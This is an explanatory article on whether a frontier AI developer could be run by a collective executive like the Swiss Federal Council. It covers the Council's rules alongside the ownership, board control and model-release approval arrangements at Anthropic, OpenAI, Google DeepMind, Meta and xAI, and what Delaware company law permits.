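# Swiss-style collective leadership or a single chief executive for a frontier AI developer

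## How does the Swiss Federal Council work, and what would its model replace in a company?

The Federal Council is the government of Switzerland. Its seven members hold equal rank, decide as one body and must each defend the result in public, and there is no prime minister above them. In almost every large company, by contrast, one chief executive runs the business from day to day and has the last word on most things. Frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are run this way too. The question is whether such a company would do better with a collective executive, a group of equals who together hold the powers a single head would otherwise have.

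No company has tested the full Swiss model, so most of the evidence comes from analogies. Comparing the model with a single chief executive is easier with a fairly exact account of what a chief executive decides and what the Swiss rules are.

### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own the company. They elect most or all of the board of directors and vote on only a few other fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. The board oversees the company, approves its largest commitments and appoints the chief executive, whom it can normally remove at any time. But a board typically meets only several times a year. Between meetings, the chief executive makes nearly all the decisions, including choosing senior staff, dividing the budget and responding to problems. The other executives advise and argue, but they work for the chief executive, who can overrule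 them even if they all disagree.

At a frontier AI developer, the decisions that matter most here are:

- whether to start training a new model, how much computing power to spend on it, and whether to hold off when the safety or security work is behind;
- whether to make a finished model available, to whom and with what safeguards (the release decision);
- whether to halt something already under way, for example by stopping a training run or withdrawing a model on which customers depend, sometimes within hours;
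- how to answer a government that wants early access to a model, restricts its sale or asks to use it for defence.

A chief executive usually makes these decisions, or at least controls which of them reach the board and in what form.

A company could use a Swiss-style body in three ways, and an argument about one may not hold for another. Seven equals could replace the chief executive at the top of management. The board itself could adopt the model, but it already votes as a group, so the change would mostly affect how it chairs its meetings, how hard it looks for consensus and whether outvoted directors must defend the outcome. Or the company could keep its chief executive and set up a separate oversight body with limited powers, for example over releases and halts.

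### Seven ministers whom parliament does not dismiss

Under the Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), the two chambers of parliament together elect the seven ministers for four years, after each general election to the lower house. They must take care that the country's regions and languages are appropriately represented. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. If nobody reaches that, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and the chambers vote again, as the Swiss Federal Council explains on its website.

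After that, a member is safe for four years, and in practice for much longer. There is no term limit and no procedure for a vote of no confidence, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council elections since 1848*. Members stay for ten years on average. Since 1848, parliament has voted out a sitting member seeking re-election only four times, most recently Ruth Metzler in 2003 and Christoph Blocher in 2007. Members normally choose when to leave, though occasionally their party or parliament pressures them to go. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister and president for 2026, is stepping down at the end of December after 11 years in government, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin to step down at end of year* (2026). Parliament will choose his successor on 9 December, according to Swissinfo's *Candidates line up to replace Swiss government minister Parmelin* (2026).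 Mid-term resignations are common enough that a committee of the lower house has proposed ending them, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss committee wants to end government resignations during legislative term*.

This job security is probably the largest gap between the Swiss model and corporate practice, where a chief executive serves only as long as the board is content. A company that copied the Swiss rules in full would replace its chief executive with seven people and also take away the board's power to dismiss them. Swissinfo's *‘One for all, all for one’*, an explanation of how the government makes decisions, describes job security as a reward for ministers who publicly defend policies they dislike. If a company adopted the rest of the model but let its board remove the seven executives one at a time, they would have the same duty without the reward.

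Switzerland's four biggest parties share the council's seven seats today. This custom developed over time. The constitution's article on the council's composition mentions regions and languages but not parties, and one party, the Radicals, governed alone for the first 43 years, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *History of the Federal Council*. The custom is a large part of why the seven members disagree, since rival parties put them there. A company has no parties, so a board that picked seven executives to carry out the same strategy could copy every written rule and still end up with much less disagreement among them.

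Each member also runs one of the seven ministries, which the Swiss call departments. Under the departmental principle, a ministry prepares and carries out the decisions in its field, while the full council makes them, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Who sits in the Swiss government?* explains. The council's *Organisationsverordnung für den Bundesrat* (2013), the ordinance on its own organisation, has the members divide the ministries among themselves after every election, so no head of government can reward an ally with a better post. The double role also has a drawback. Pascal Sciarini, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, told Swissinfo that ministers with very wide portfolios increasingly concentrate on their own field, lose sight of the larger strategy and have less to contribute on other ministries' proposals.

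Parliament elects one of the seven as president each December for a one-year term, and the Swiss constitution bars the outgoing president from serving as president or vice-president the following year. The president keeps a ministry, as Parmelin has done. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997), the main statute on how the government works, requires the president to chair the meetings, prepare the agenda and seek conciliation on disputed points. It also allows the president to order an investigation into a specific matter and to instruct a colleague to bring an item to the council by a certain date. The president cannot decide for the others except in emergencies, so a company would call this person a chair.

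### One item of business, from draft to minutes

About 2,500 items come before the council each year, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Decision-making*. One might be a proposal from the ministry responsible for transport to tighten an ordinance on railway tunnel safety.

The lead office writes a draft and sends it to every other office with a stake in it, including those that review legal and financial matters. The Swiss Federal Council's *Government and Administration Organisation Ordinance* (1998) requires officials to settle as many differences as they can during this office consultation. The lead office may consult fewer offices or skip the consultation, but only in exceptional cases and with a justification.

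The transport minister then signs the proposal, which opens the joint reporting procedure. The Federal Chancellery, the council's central staff office, sends the proposal to all the other ministries. Any of them can object in writing, and the transport ministry replies. The Chancellery gathers the objections and replies into a list of differences, which the seven ministers have in front of them at the meeting. The Chancellery draws up the agenda four days ahead, according to its *Federal Council Affairs Section*. On the day before the meeting, the president goes through the list of differences with the two vice-chancellors and the Federal Chancellor, who heads the Chancellery, according to the handbook for ministers, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Aide-Mémoire für die Mitglieder des Bundesrates und die Bundeskanzlerin oder den Bundeskanzler* (2014).

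The council meets once a week, usually on a Wednesday at nine, and works from colour-coded lists, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council meeting*. The orange list holds uncontested items and the blue list holds replies to parliament. The white list holds politically important items and the green list holds confidential ones, and the council discusses the items on these two lists in detail, occasionally over several meetings. If no ministry objected to the tunnel rule, it goes on the orange list and passes with little or no discussion. If the finance ministry still disputes the cost, the rule goes on the white list. The president speaks first, followed by the transport minister, the vice-president and the remaining members in order of seniority, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. The Federal Chancellor may also speak but has no vote.

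Afterwards the Chancellery sends the decision to the ministries and finalises the minutes, which record the main points of the discussion and the result. The council approves the minutes at its next meeting. The transport minister and the government's spokesperson explain the decision at a press conference, according to the Swiss Federal Council's account of how it informs the public.

The Swiss Federal Council relies heavily on the written stages before its meetings. According to the Federal Chancellery, it meets 40 to 60 times a year for a total of about 100 hours, an average of 2.4 minutes for each of 2,500 items. The council can work this way only because officials have dealt with most items before the meeting and a staff office outside the seven ministries runs the paperwork. If a company appointed seven equal heads without such an office, they would probably spend their time on matters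 that one person used to settle quickly.

In the written stages before the council decides, every minister sees the proposal, can object in writing and gets an answer. In a company with a single head, the executive in charge of safety has that right only if the chief executive or the board grants it. A company could adopt this part of the Swiss procedure without changing anyone's title.

The comparison is also weaker because the great majority of the council's decisions concern matters that then go back to parliament, such as draft laws, the budget and opinions on parliamentary proposals. Parliament can change or reject them. A company's decision to release a model gets no such review unless the company or a government arranges one, and the company cannot fully take back a model once others have copied it.

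### Votes, and the duty to defend the result

The Federal Council's seven members try to reach consensus before voting. According to the Council's own page, *Governing*, "an actual vote is rarely held". The Council reasons that a decision can last only if everyone who made it can support it, even with reservations. The Council also concedes there that reaching consensus can be "a demanding and protracted process".

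When the council does vote, Article 19 of the Government and Administration Organisation Act applies. At least four members must be present. A majority of votes decides, and members may abstain. The chair also votes, and in a tie the chair's vote counts twice, except in elections. In the English translation, "a valid decision requires the votes of at least three members", which could mean that three members must take part in the vote or that three must vote in favour.

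The English version of the Act has no legal force, so the official German text governs. Under that text, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Regierungs- und Verwaltungsorganisationsgesetz* (1997), a decision is valid only if it "wenigstens die Stimmen von drei Mitgliedern auf sich vereinigt", meaning that at least three members vote for it. If four members attend and vote two to one with one abstention, the proposal fails despite having a majority.

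If the finance minister is ill, the other six members could split three to three on the tunnel rule. The president's vote would then count twice, so the rule would pass four to three if the president supported it and fail by the same margin if the president opposed it. A tie is impossible when all seven vote, so the casting vote matters only when a member is absent, abstains or has to leave because of a personal interest in the matter. The table shows these and other cases.

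| Present | For | Against | Abstaining | President's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | either way | passes |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | for | passes, 4 to 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | against | fails, 3 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | either way | passes |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | either way | fails: only two members in favour |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | for | no valid decision: too few present |

The outcome of a two-to-two tie is less clear. The president's doubled vote would produce three votes in favour, but the German wording refers to members, and only two members would be in favour, so on a plain reading the proposal fails.

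So three of the seven ministers can sometimes bind the whole government. Under the collegiality rule in Article 12 of the Act, the council reaches its decisions as a collegial body, and its members represent those decisions. The three who voted against the tunnel rule must therefore speak for it in public, and so must the absent finance minister. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, a minister who appears in parliament also presents the council's view, and must get the council's agreement before taking a position on a motion that its earlier decisions do not cover.

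In practice, this means ministers sometimes campaign against their own parties. In 2023 the government campaigned for a law to reach climate neutrality by 2050. The environment minister, Albert Rösti, backed it in public, although he was a former president of the Swiss People's Party, which opposed it. A year later Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, a Social Democrat, led the government's campaign against a pension rise that was very popular in her party. Swissinfo, which describes both cases, remarks that nobody will ever know what Rösti would have said as an ordinary politician.

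Secrecy protects this unity. The meetings and the joint reporting procedure are closed to the public, and the minutes stay secret for 30 years unless they leak. The handbook requires ministers to keep their copy of the minutes locked away and return it when they leave office. When they brief their staff after a meeting, they are to explain the decisions without reporting who argued what. At an AI developer, an equivalent rule would prevent employees and the public from finding out which of the seven had opposed a release. The company would have to decide whether the board could find out.

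Finally, Article 4 of the Act makes the council collectively responsible for how it governs, including the members who opposed a given decision. The handbook describes this responsibility as political. Financial liability is separate, and someone harmed by a minister's official act can claim compensation only from the state. Critics think that sharing responsibility in this way leaves nobody to blame, and this objection is at least as strong for a company.

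### When there is no time for a meeting

A weekly meeting is too slow for some decisions, so the Swiss rules give the seven members faster ways to decide together. Any member can ask for a meeting at any time. The handbook requires ministers to be reachable at almost any hour, with a contact list for weekends and holidays. In an emergency, the ministry concerned alerts the president and the Chancellery, which immediately arranges an extra meeting, a conference call or a vote by circulating papers. Decisions that the seven make in writing or by phone have the same force as those they make in person.

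Under Article 26 of the Act, the president may order precautionary measures in urgent cases. If the council cannot arrange a meeting of any kind, the president decides in its place. The president must afterwards submit these decisions to the council for approval, but the article sets no deadline and gives no procedure for what happens if the other members refuse. It also allows the council to save time by letting the president handle mainly formal business, even when there is no emergency.

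The council as a whole has emergency powers that are separate from the president's. Under Article 185 of the constitution, the seven members together may issue ordinances without waiting for parliament when serious disorder or a threat to security is imminent. Such an ordinance lapses after six months unless the council has sent parliament a draft law by then. The council had to move very quickly in the bank rescues of 2008 and 2023, and its record there is better evidence of how fast it can act than the legal text.

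For an AI developer, Article 26 best fits precautionary measures that others can review later and perhaps undo, such as stopping a training run or suspending access to a model. If six colleagues disagree the next morning, the company has lost some hours and some money. Approval after the fact is worth much less for a release, which is harder to undo.

The Act is stricter about small groups. Under Article 23 the council may form committees, normally of three members, to prepare its discussions or negotiate on its behalf with other authorities and private parties. These committees cannot make decisions and must report regularly to the full council. Without this limit, the equality of the seven members could gradually erode, with three ministers settling foreign affairs, another three settling finance, and the full council approving both at its weekly meeting with little scrutiny. The drawback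 is that every important matter has to pass through the same seven people. The leaders of a company that trains and sells models around the clock would be strongly tempted to let a committee of three decide.

### Reforms that parliament rejected

The Swiss have tried to change this arrangement, mostly arguing that seven people have too much to do and that nobody leads them. The longest attempt ran from 2001 to 2013, according to Bühlmann and Hirter (2025) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle from the University of Bern.

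The government first proposed a second tier of ministers. Each of the seven would get a "delegated minister" with defined tasks, who would count as a member of the government in parliament and abroad. The delegated ministers could make proposals in the enlarged cabinet but could not vote, so only the seven would have made decisions. This would have reduced their workload and kept the seven equal. In 2003 the upper house agreed that reform was necessary but rejected the second tier. It voted 26 to 8 for nine full members over a plan to give each minister a deputy.

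With more ministers, each would have a narrower portfolio and more time for the council's shared business. The argument against expansion is that agreement gets harder with each added member. Swissinfo quotes Sciarini as saying, "It's hard enough to maintain collegiality with seven ministers". The lower house was also sceptical of having nine members. In 2004 it voted 140 to 23 to send the whole package back to the government and asked for new models. Blocher, then a member of the council, had told the house that his colleagues were no longer very enthusiastic about their original plan either.

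The government's handling of the troubles at the bank UBS and of a diplomatic conflict with Libya revived the debate. In 2010 parliament's oversight committees found serious leadership failures, too little information sharing and a lack of mutual trust, which they said had helped cause the crises. Bühlmann (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, adds that the committees mainly criticized one minister, Hans-Rudolf Merz, for informing the others and reacting far too late. The council conceded that it should have heard about UBS earlier, but denied that its members mistrusted one another.

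The proposed remedy was a stronger presidency. In 2003 the government opposed any term longer than one year because it feared the effect on collegiality. In 2010 it proposed a two-year term without immediate re-election, arguing that a longer term would make it easier to lead the council, represent the country abroad and use the experience a president had gained. The People's Party opposed longer terms in general, the Christian Democrats thought two years too short, and the Social Democrats and the Radicals found the plan broadly workable. Even the boldest version in the upper house's committee, in 2002, would have allowed a president two consecutive two-year terms but no authority to instruct the other ministers. The lower house refused to take up the two-year term in 2012, and the upper house followed in March 2013.

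A revision of the Act survived, and most of it concerns information. The Chancellery gained a larger role in detecting crises early, and the president got a small permanent staff. The government had also promised fuller minutes summarising the discussion as well as the decision, but it ruled out a verbatim record because ministers would then speak less freely. Since January 2014, the law has required each of the seven to tell the others regularly about the business of his or her ministry, "in particular about related risks and possible challenges".

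## Who has the final say at the leading AI developers today?

Every leading AI developer had a single chief executive in December 2026, but the companies differ in who has authority over that person. At Meta, and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, hardly anyone does, because the chief executive also dominates the shareholder vote. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. Anthropic comes closest to the Swiss arrangement, at least in numbers, because its seven co-founders jointly hold a majority of the general shareholder vote. But they hold it as owners, and the company they own is still run by a single chief executive.

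### Two groups choose Anthropic's directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Before the listing it described five classes of shares in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing with the US securities regulator:

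- Class A shares are the ordinary ones that the public can buy. Each has one vote, and all of them together make up 49.9% of the general shareholder vote.
- Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Most of the holders are business partners.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. It belongs to the Founder LLC, a limited liability company that the seven co-founders set up for the purpose.
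- Class T is also a single share. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elect and remove most of the directors.
- Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders. They carry a vote on a few specified matters and no claim on profits.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The general vote fills three, so the Founder LLC can fill all three by itself. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust fills the other four, one of which needs an additional approval. The founders therefore cannot elect a majority of the board, and the trust has no say in an ordinary shareholder vote.

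Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, hold two of the three general board seats, and Daniela chairs the board. By early October the trust had filled three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

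Since the board appoints and removes the chief executive, four directors from the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei even if all seven founders objected. With only three in place, they could not do so alone. The charter in force before the listing also gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. In early October the board had three directors from the trust and three others, so Amodei would have settled any split between the two groups.

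Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed, and it is not clear whether the tie-breaking rule survived. If it did, then with all seven seats filled it would matter only in the same cases as the Swiss president's casting vote, such as when a director is absent. But the Swiss president only chairs the council, while Anthropic's rule gave the extra vote to the person the board supervises.

Some of Anthropic's largest owners have no part in this. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, all in Class N. They do have some influence through contracts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and about $10 billion of its conditional financing was still outstanding after the listing. Zinner notes that the existence of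 such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a delayed release could cost the company funding as well as sales, whether it was led by one chief executive or seven heads.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The Founder LLC has seven members: the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. A majority of them directs the Class F share, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

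If four of Anthropic's seven founders oppose a shareholder proposal, it fails even if every Class A holder supports it, because Class A shares carry only 49.9% of the vote. A proposal backed by 70% of the Class A votes would get about 35% of the total. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%, and the founders can give away nearly all their own stock and keep the vote. Each has pledged to give away 80%. Each owns about 240 million shares, and by Lichtenberg's figures the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, less than Amazon does.

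Unless most of the founders agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. In the example, 70% of the 50.1% would count in favor of the proposal, which would pass with 70% of the total vote.

On a yes-or-no question this cannot happen while all seven vote, because one side always has at least four. It can happen when a founder abstains, when an election has several candidates, or when one founder has left and the other six split three to three. The founders also own Class A shares, so their personal votes presumably count towards the split that decides the outcome in those cases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, may have a little more weight here than the other founders. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts that let the chief executive cast the votes of two charities that own shares.

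A founder's membership ends with resignation, death, the sale of too many shares or removal for "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. The list does not include dismissal from a job without cause, so if it is complete, the chief executive could not shrink the group by firing a co-founder who had voted against him.

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Reuters, the founders' successors also count, so the share could outlast some of the original seven. Power would be very concentrated just before that point, because with three members left, any two could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

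### The trust, and how founders and employees can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small collective with five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees own no Anthropic shares and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced Bernanke's appointment.

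The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Nobody outside the trust elects them, whereas the Swiss parliament elects that country's ministers. The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on that committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. One of the company's top two executives therefore learns early who is about to join the body meant to check the company, though notice alone doesn't let her block the appointment.

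Four days before Anthropic published its IPO filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the company's trust as an opaque body that could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing gives the trustees a narrower role, in which they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy and influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

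The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. The earlier charter required advance notice to the trust of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The writer known as loops presumes that this notice was meant to let the trust's directors stop those steps. If so, the power to block would belong to the directors, who would need a majority on the board. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits, so outsiders can check much of this.

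The trust is less secure than four seats out of seven suggest. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. After the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Overruling the trust is probably the most important use of the Class E shares. The founders' 50.1% is not enough to do it alone, so the staff could decide a conflict between the founders and the trust. Rijo reports that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the shares. This keeps rivals' employees out of such a vote, but it also excludes people who quit in protest and join another developer.

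Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors in a single year. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The present membership supports this view, since none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's filing lists it first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise.

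### The Founder LLC and the Federal Council, rule by rule

Both bodies have seven members of equal rank who decide by majority, but most of the other rules differ.

| Rule | Federal Council | Founder LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Parliament, every four years | The co-founders set it up with themselves as members |
| How a member leaves | Resignation, or defeat when seeking re-election | Resignation, death, selling too many shares, removal for cause |
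| Votes needed | A majority of votes, with at least three members in favour | A majority of members, so four of seven |
| If there is no majority | In a tie, the president's vote counts twice | The share follows the split of the Class A votes |
| What it decides | About 2,500 items of government business a year | General shareholder votes, including the election of three directors |
| Members' other work | Each heads a ministry | Senior posts in a company with one chief executive |
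| If members leave | Parliament elects a replacement | The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders |

The most important difference is that the Federal Council governs, whereas the Founder LLC votes on matters put to shareholders. The LLC has no weekly agenda of company business and does not choose senior staff or divide the budget. It also cannot appoint the chief executive, because the board does that and the LLC elects only a minority of the board. If four founders thought Anthropic should postpone a model, they could not order the delay as members of the LLC. They could try to persuade Dario Amodei, or replace up to three directors at the next election.

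The members' jobs also complicate their equality. Brown and Olah each have one vote in the LLC, the same as Amodei, but he runs the company where Brown is chief compute officer and Olah leads research, so he can overrule them at work. Swiss ministers also have two roles, but no minister is another's superior in either.

Swiss ministers come from rival parties, while Anthropic's founders, some of whom had known one another for years, left OpenAI together in 2020. Reuters describes them as close-knit and still united. The deadlock rule shows that they have at least planned for disagreement. But the Founder LLC was only a few weeks old in December 2026, so it provides little evidence yet of how seven equals behave when they fall out. It also doesn't test the duty to defend a decision in public, because a shareholder vote on a director hardly needs a public defense, while a release that three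 of seven leaders had opposed would need one.

The LLC does show that founders can write joint control into a company's charter and keep it when the company goes public. Anthropic's listing spread power beyond the chief executive, whereas SpaceX's, as the same Reuters report notes, concentrated it in Elon Musk. Sharing Amodei's job among the seven would be a much larger step.

### Two signatures on a release at Anthropic

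Anthropic's rules for releasing a model are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Under the May 2025 version, staff report on how dangerous a new model's abilities are and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the trust but need approval from neither, and the founders do not vote as a group. Changes to the policy itself do need the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

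So two people sign, and both have belonged to the Founder LLC since Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. This is more than most companies require, but it falls short of a collective decision because one signatory is the chief executive and the other works under him. If a majority of the seven founders had to agree, the chief executive could be outvoted.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, to a limited-access programme. According to the filing, the company has also chosen not to build image and video generators, so that its computing power goes to research and safety. Formally, the decision not to build generators is a matter of strategy, which management proposes and the board oversees.

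In late October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust had elected both, so the directors it elected consider safety questions without an Amodei present, at least at committee level. The trustees can also comment publicly through the commentary that ends Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. That lets them criticise a release afterwards, when it may be too late to reverse it.

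### OpenAI: one decision-maker and a committee that can stop a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and still has one at the top. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, on conditions it had agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. After the change, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

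The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special rights to appoint and remove all its directors, not through its 26% stake. The directors appoint the chief executive, Sam Altman, and can dismiss him, as an earlier board did in 2023, though he returned within days. Formally, the Foundation's board has the final say, and it decides collectively by vote.

In practice, the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began, and Altman sat on both, so the Foundation provided little independent oversight of the company. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who sat only on the Foundation's board. He chaired its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

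Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group ordinarily examines the evidence before a release and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

One person at OpenAI can therefore approve a release, and a small committee can then block it. Of the three places where a company could use a Swiss-style body, this arrangement is closest to the third, a separate oversight body with limited powers. But unlike a proposal in Bern, which fails unless enough ministers support it, a release at OpenAI goes ahead unless the committee steps in. To do so, the committee must notice the problem, get the information and be willing to stop a product that the company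 wants to sell.

The conditions behind this structure could also change. Fortune quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The same article reports on a paper that argues Anthropic's structure is preferable, but that neither company has resolved the tension between its mission and its investors.

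### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: founders' votes

The other three developers belong to larger companies whose founders hold special shares. Such shares are common in the industry. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis runs it and answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, whom Alphabet's board can dismiss. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. In 2025 this gave them a little over half of all votes together, but neither had a majority alone. They can elect the entire board if they agree, but if they disagree, the other shareholders decide, much as they would at Anthropic when the seven founders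 are deadlocked. Page and Brin have the most votes, but neither manages the company as chief executive.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees for release decisions than the others do. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a Google model comes close to a dangerous level of ability, an internal governance body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council must review and approve the plan for handling the risk. Google may release a model that has reached such a level only after the appropriate body has accepted the argument that it is safe enough. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI required this kind of advance group approval in 2025. But a council of employees has limited power to resist a determined chief executive, and outsiders cannot tell how often these councils have refused approval.

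Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds about 60% of the votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. In theory the board can dismiss him, but he has enough votes to elect a different board. Other shareholders can only try to persuade him. For years some of them raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to the same report. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team considers a new model's risk assessment and can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The framework does not name the team's members, but all of Meta's managers ultimately work for Zuckerberg.

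xAI, which makes the Grok models, has an even shorter chain of command. SpaceX took the company over in February 2026 and later went public. Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, and its dual-class shares give him significant voting power. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI planned to put particular employees in charge of particular risks, but it named no officer or committee with the final say over a release, so that decision falls to whoever runs the company.

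### Where power is shared and where one person holds it

The table sets out the position at each company. The last column follows the safety frameworks that the companies published in 2025.

| Company | Shareholder votes | Choice of directors | Top management | Approval of a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shared: seven founders direct 50.1% | Shared: the trust elects four, the general vote three | Single: Dario Amodei | Two people: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
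| OpenAI | Shared: the Foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors | Shared: the Foundation's board | Single: Sam Altman | Single, but a committee can reverse it |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Shared: Page and Brin have just over half together | Shared: Page and Brin, if they agree | Single at each level: Hassabis, under Pichai | Shared: internal councils, for models near a dangerous level |
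| Meta | Single: Zuckerberg has about 60% | Single: Zuckerberg | Single: Zuckerberg | A leadership team under Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Concentrated in Musk | Concentrated in Musk | Single: Musk | No approver named |

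## Would company law and shareholders allow seven equal heads?

American company law would allow seven equal heads, and German law makes joint management the default. The US rules on who signs the accounts also allow for several heads. The job security of the Swiss model is harder to copy, because a board that appointed seven executives could normally dismiss any of them the next day. Each way around this has gaps, and some need the consent of shareholders, who tend to dislike anything that weakens their votes.

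### Delaware law does not require a chief executive

Anthropic, OpenAI Group and Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies, so Delaware law governs their internal affairs. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

The two sections of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* that matter most here, 141 and 142, do not mention a chief executive. Section 141 says a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", so the board can hire officers to do the managing. Under section 142, the company's bylaws (its internal rules) or a board resolution set out which officers it has, with their titles and duties. One officer must keep the minutes of shareholders' and directors' meetings, and there must be enough officers to sign stock certificates and certain legal documents.

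A Delaware board could abolish the post of chief executive at its next meeting. It would create seven officers of equal rank, give them the chief executive's powers jointly and set their voting rules. If the bylaws include the post, the board could usually amend them. Shareholders would not need to vote, but a later board could reverse the change just as easily.

A charter provision would last longer, because the board normally needs a shareholder vote to change the charter. Section 141 lets a company's charter transfer some or all of the board's powers to other people. A charter could, for instance, give seven office-holders the final say on release decisions. Listed companies rarely use this option, so there is little evidence of how large a transfer the courts would accept.

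The board could also manage the company itself, with seven directors who each run part of it. Delaware law permits this, but stock exchange rules limit it. Nasdaq normally requires most directors to be independent of management. A controlled company such as Anthropic is exempt from that rule, but it still needs an audit committee of at least three independent directors. Seven full-time executives would have to share the board with at least three outsiders, who would have equal votes.

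Delaware's default voting rules for boards are close to the Federal Council's. Four of seven directors make a quorum, and a decision takes a majority of those present. But if all seven members attend and vote three to two in favour with two abstentions, the motion passes in the Federal Council and fails on a Delaware board, where it needs four votes. A tied motion fails unless the charter gives one director extra votes, which section 141 allows. A board can meet by phone, but it can decide in writing only if every director consents, so one opponent can force a meeting.

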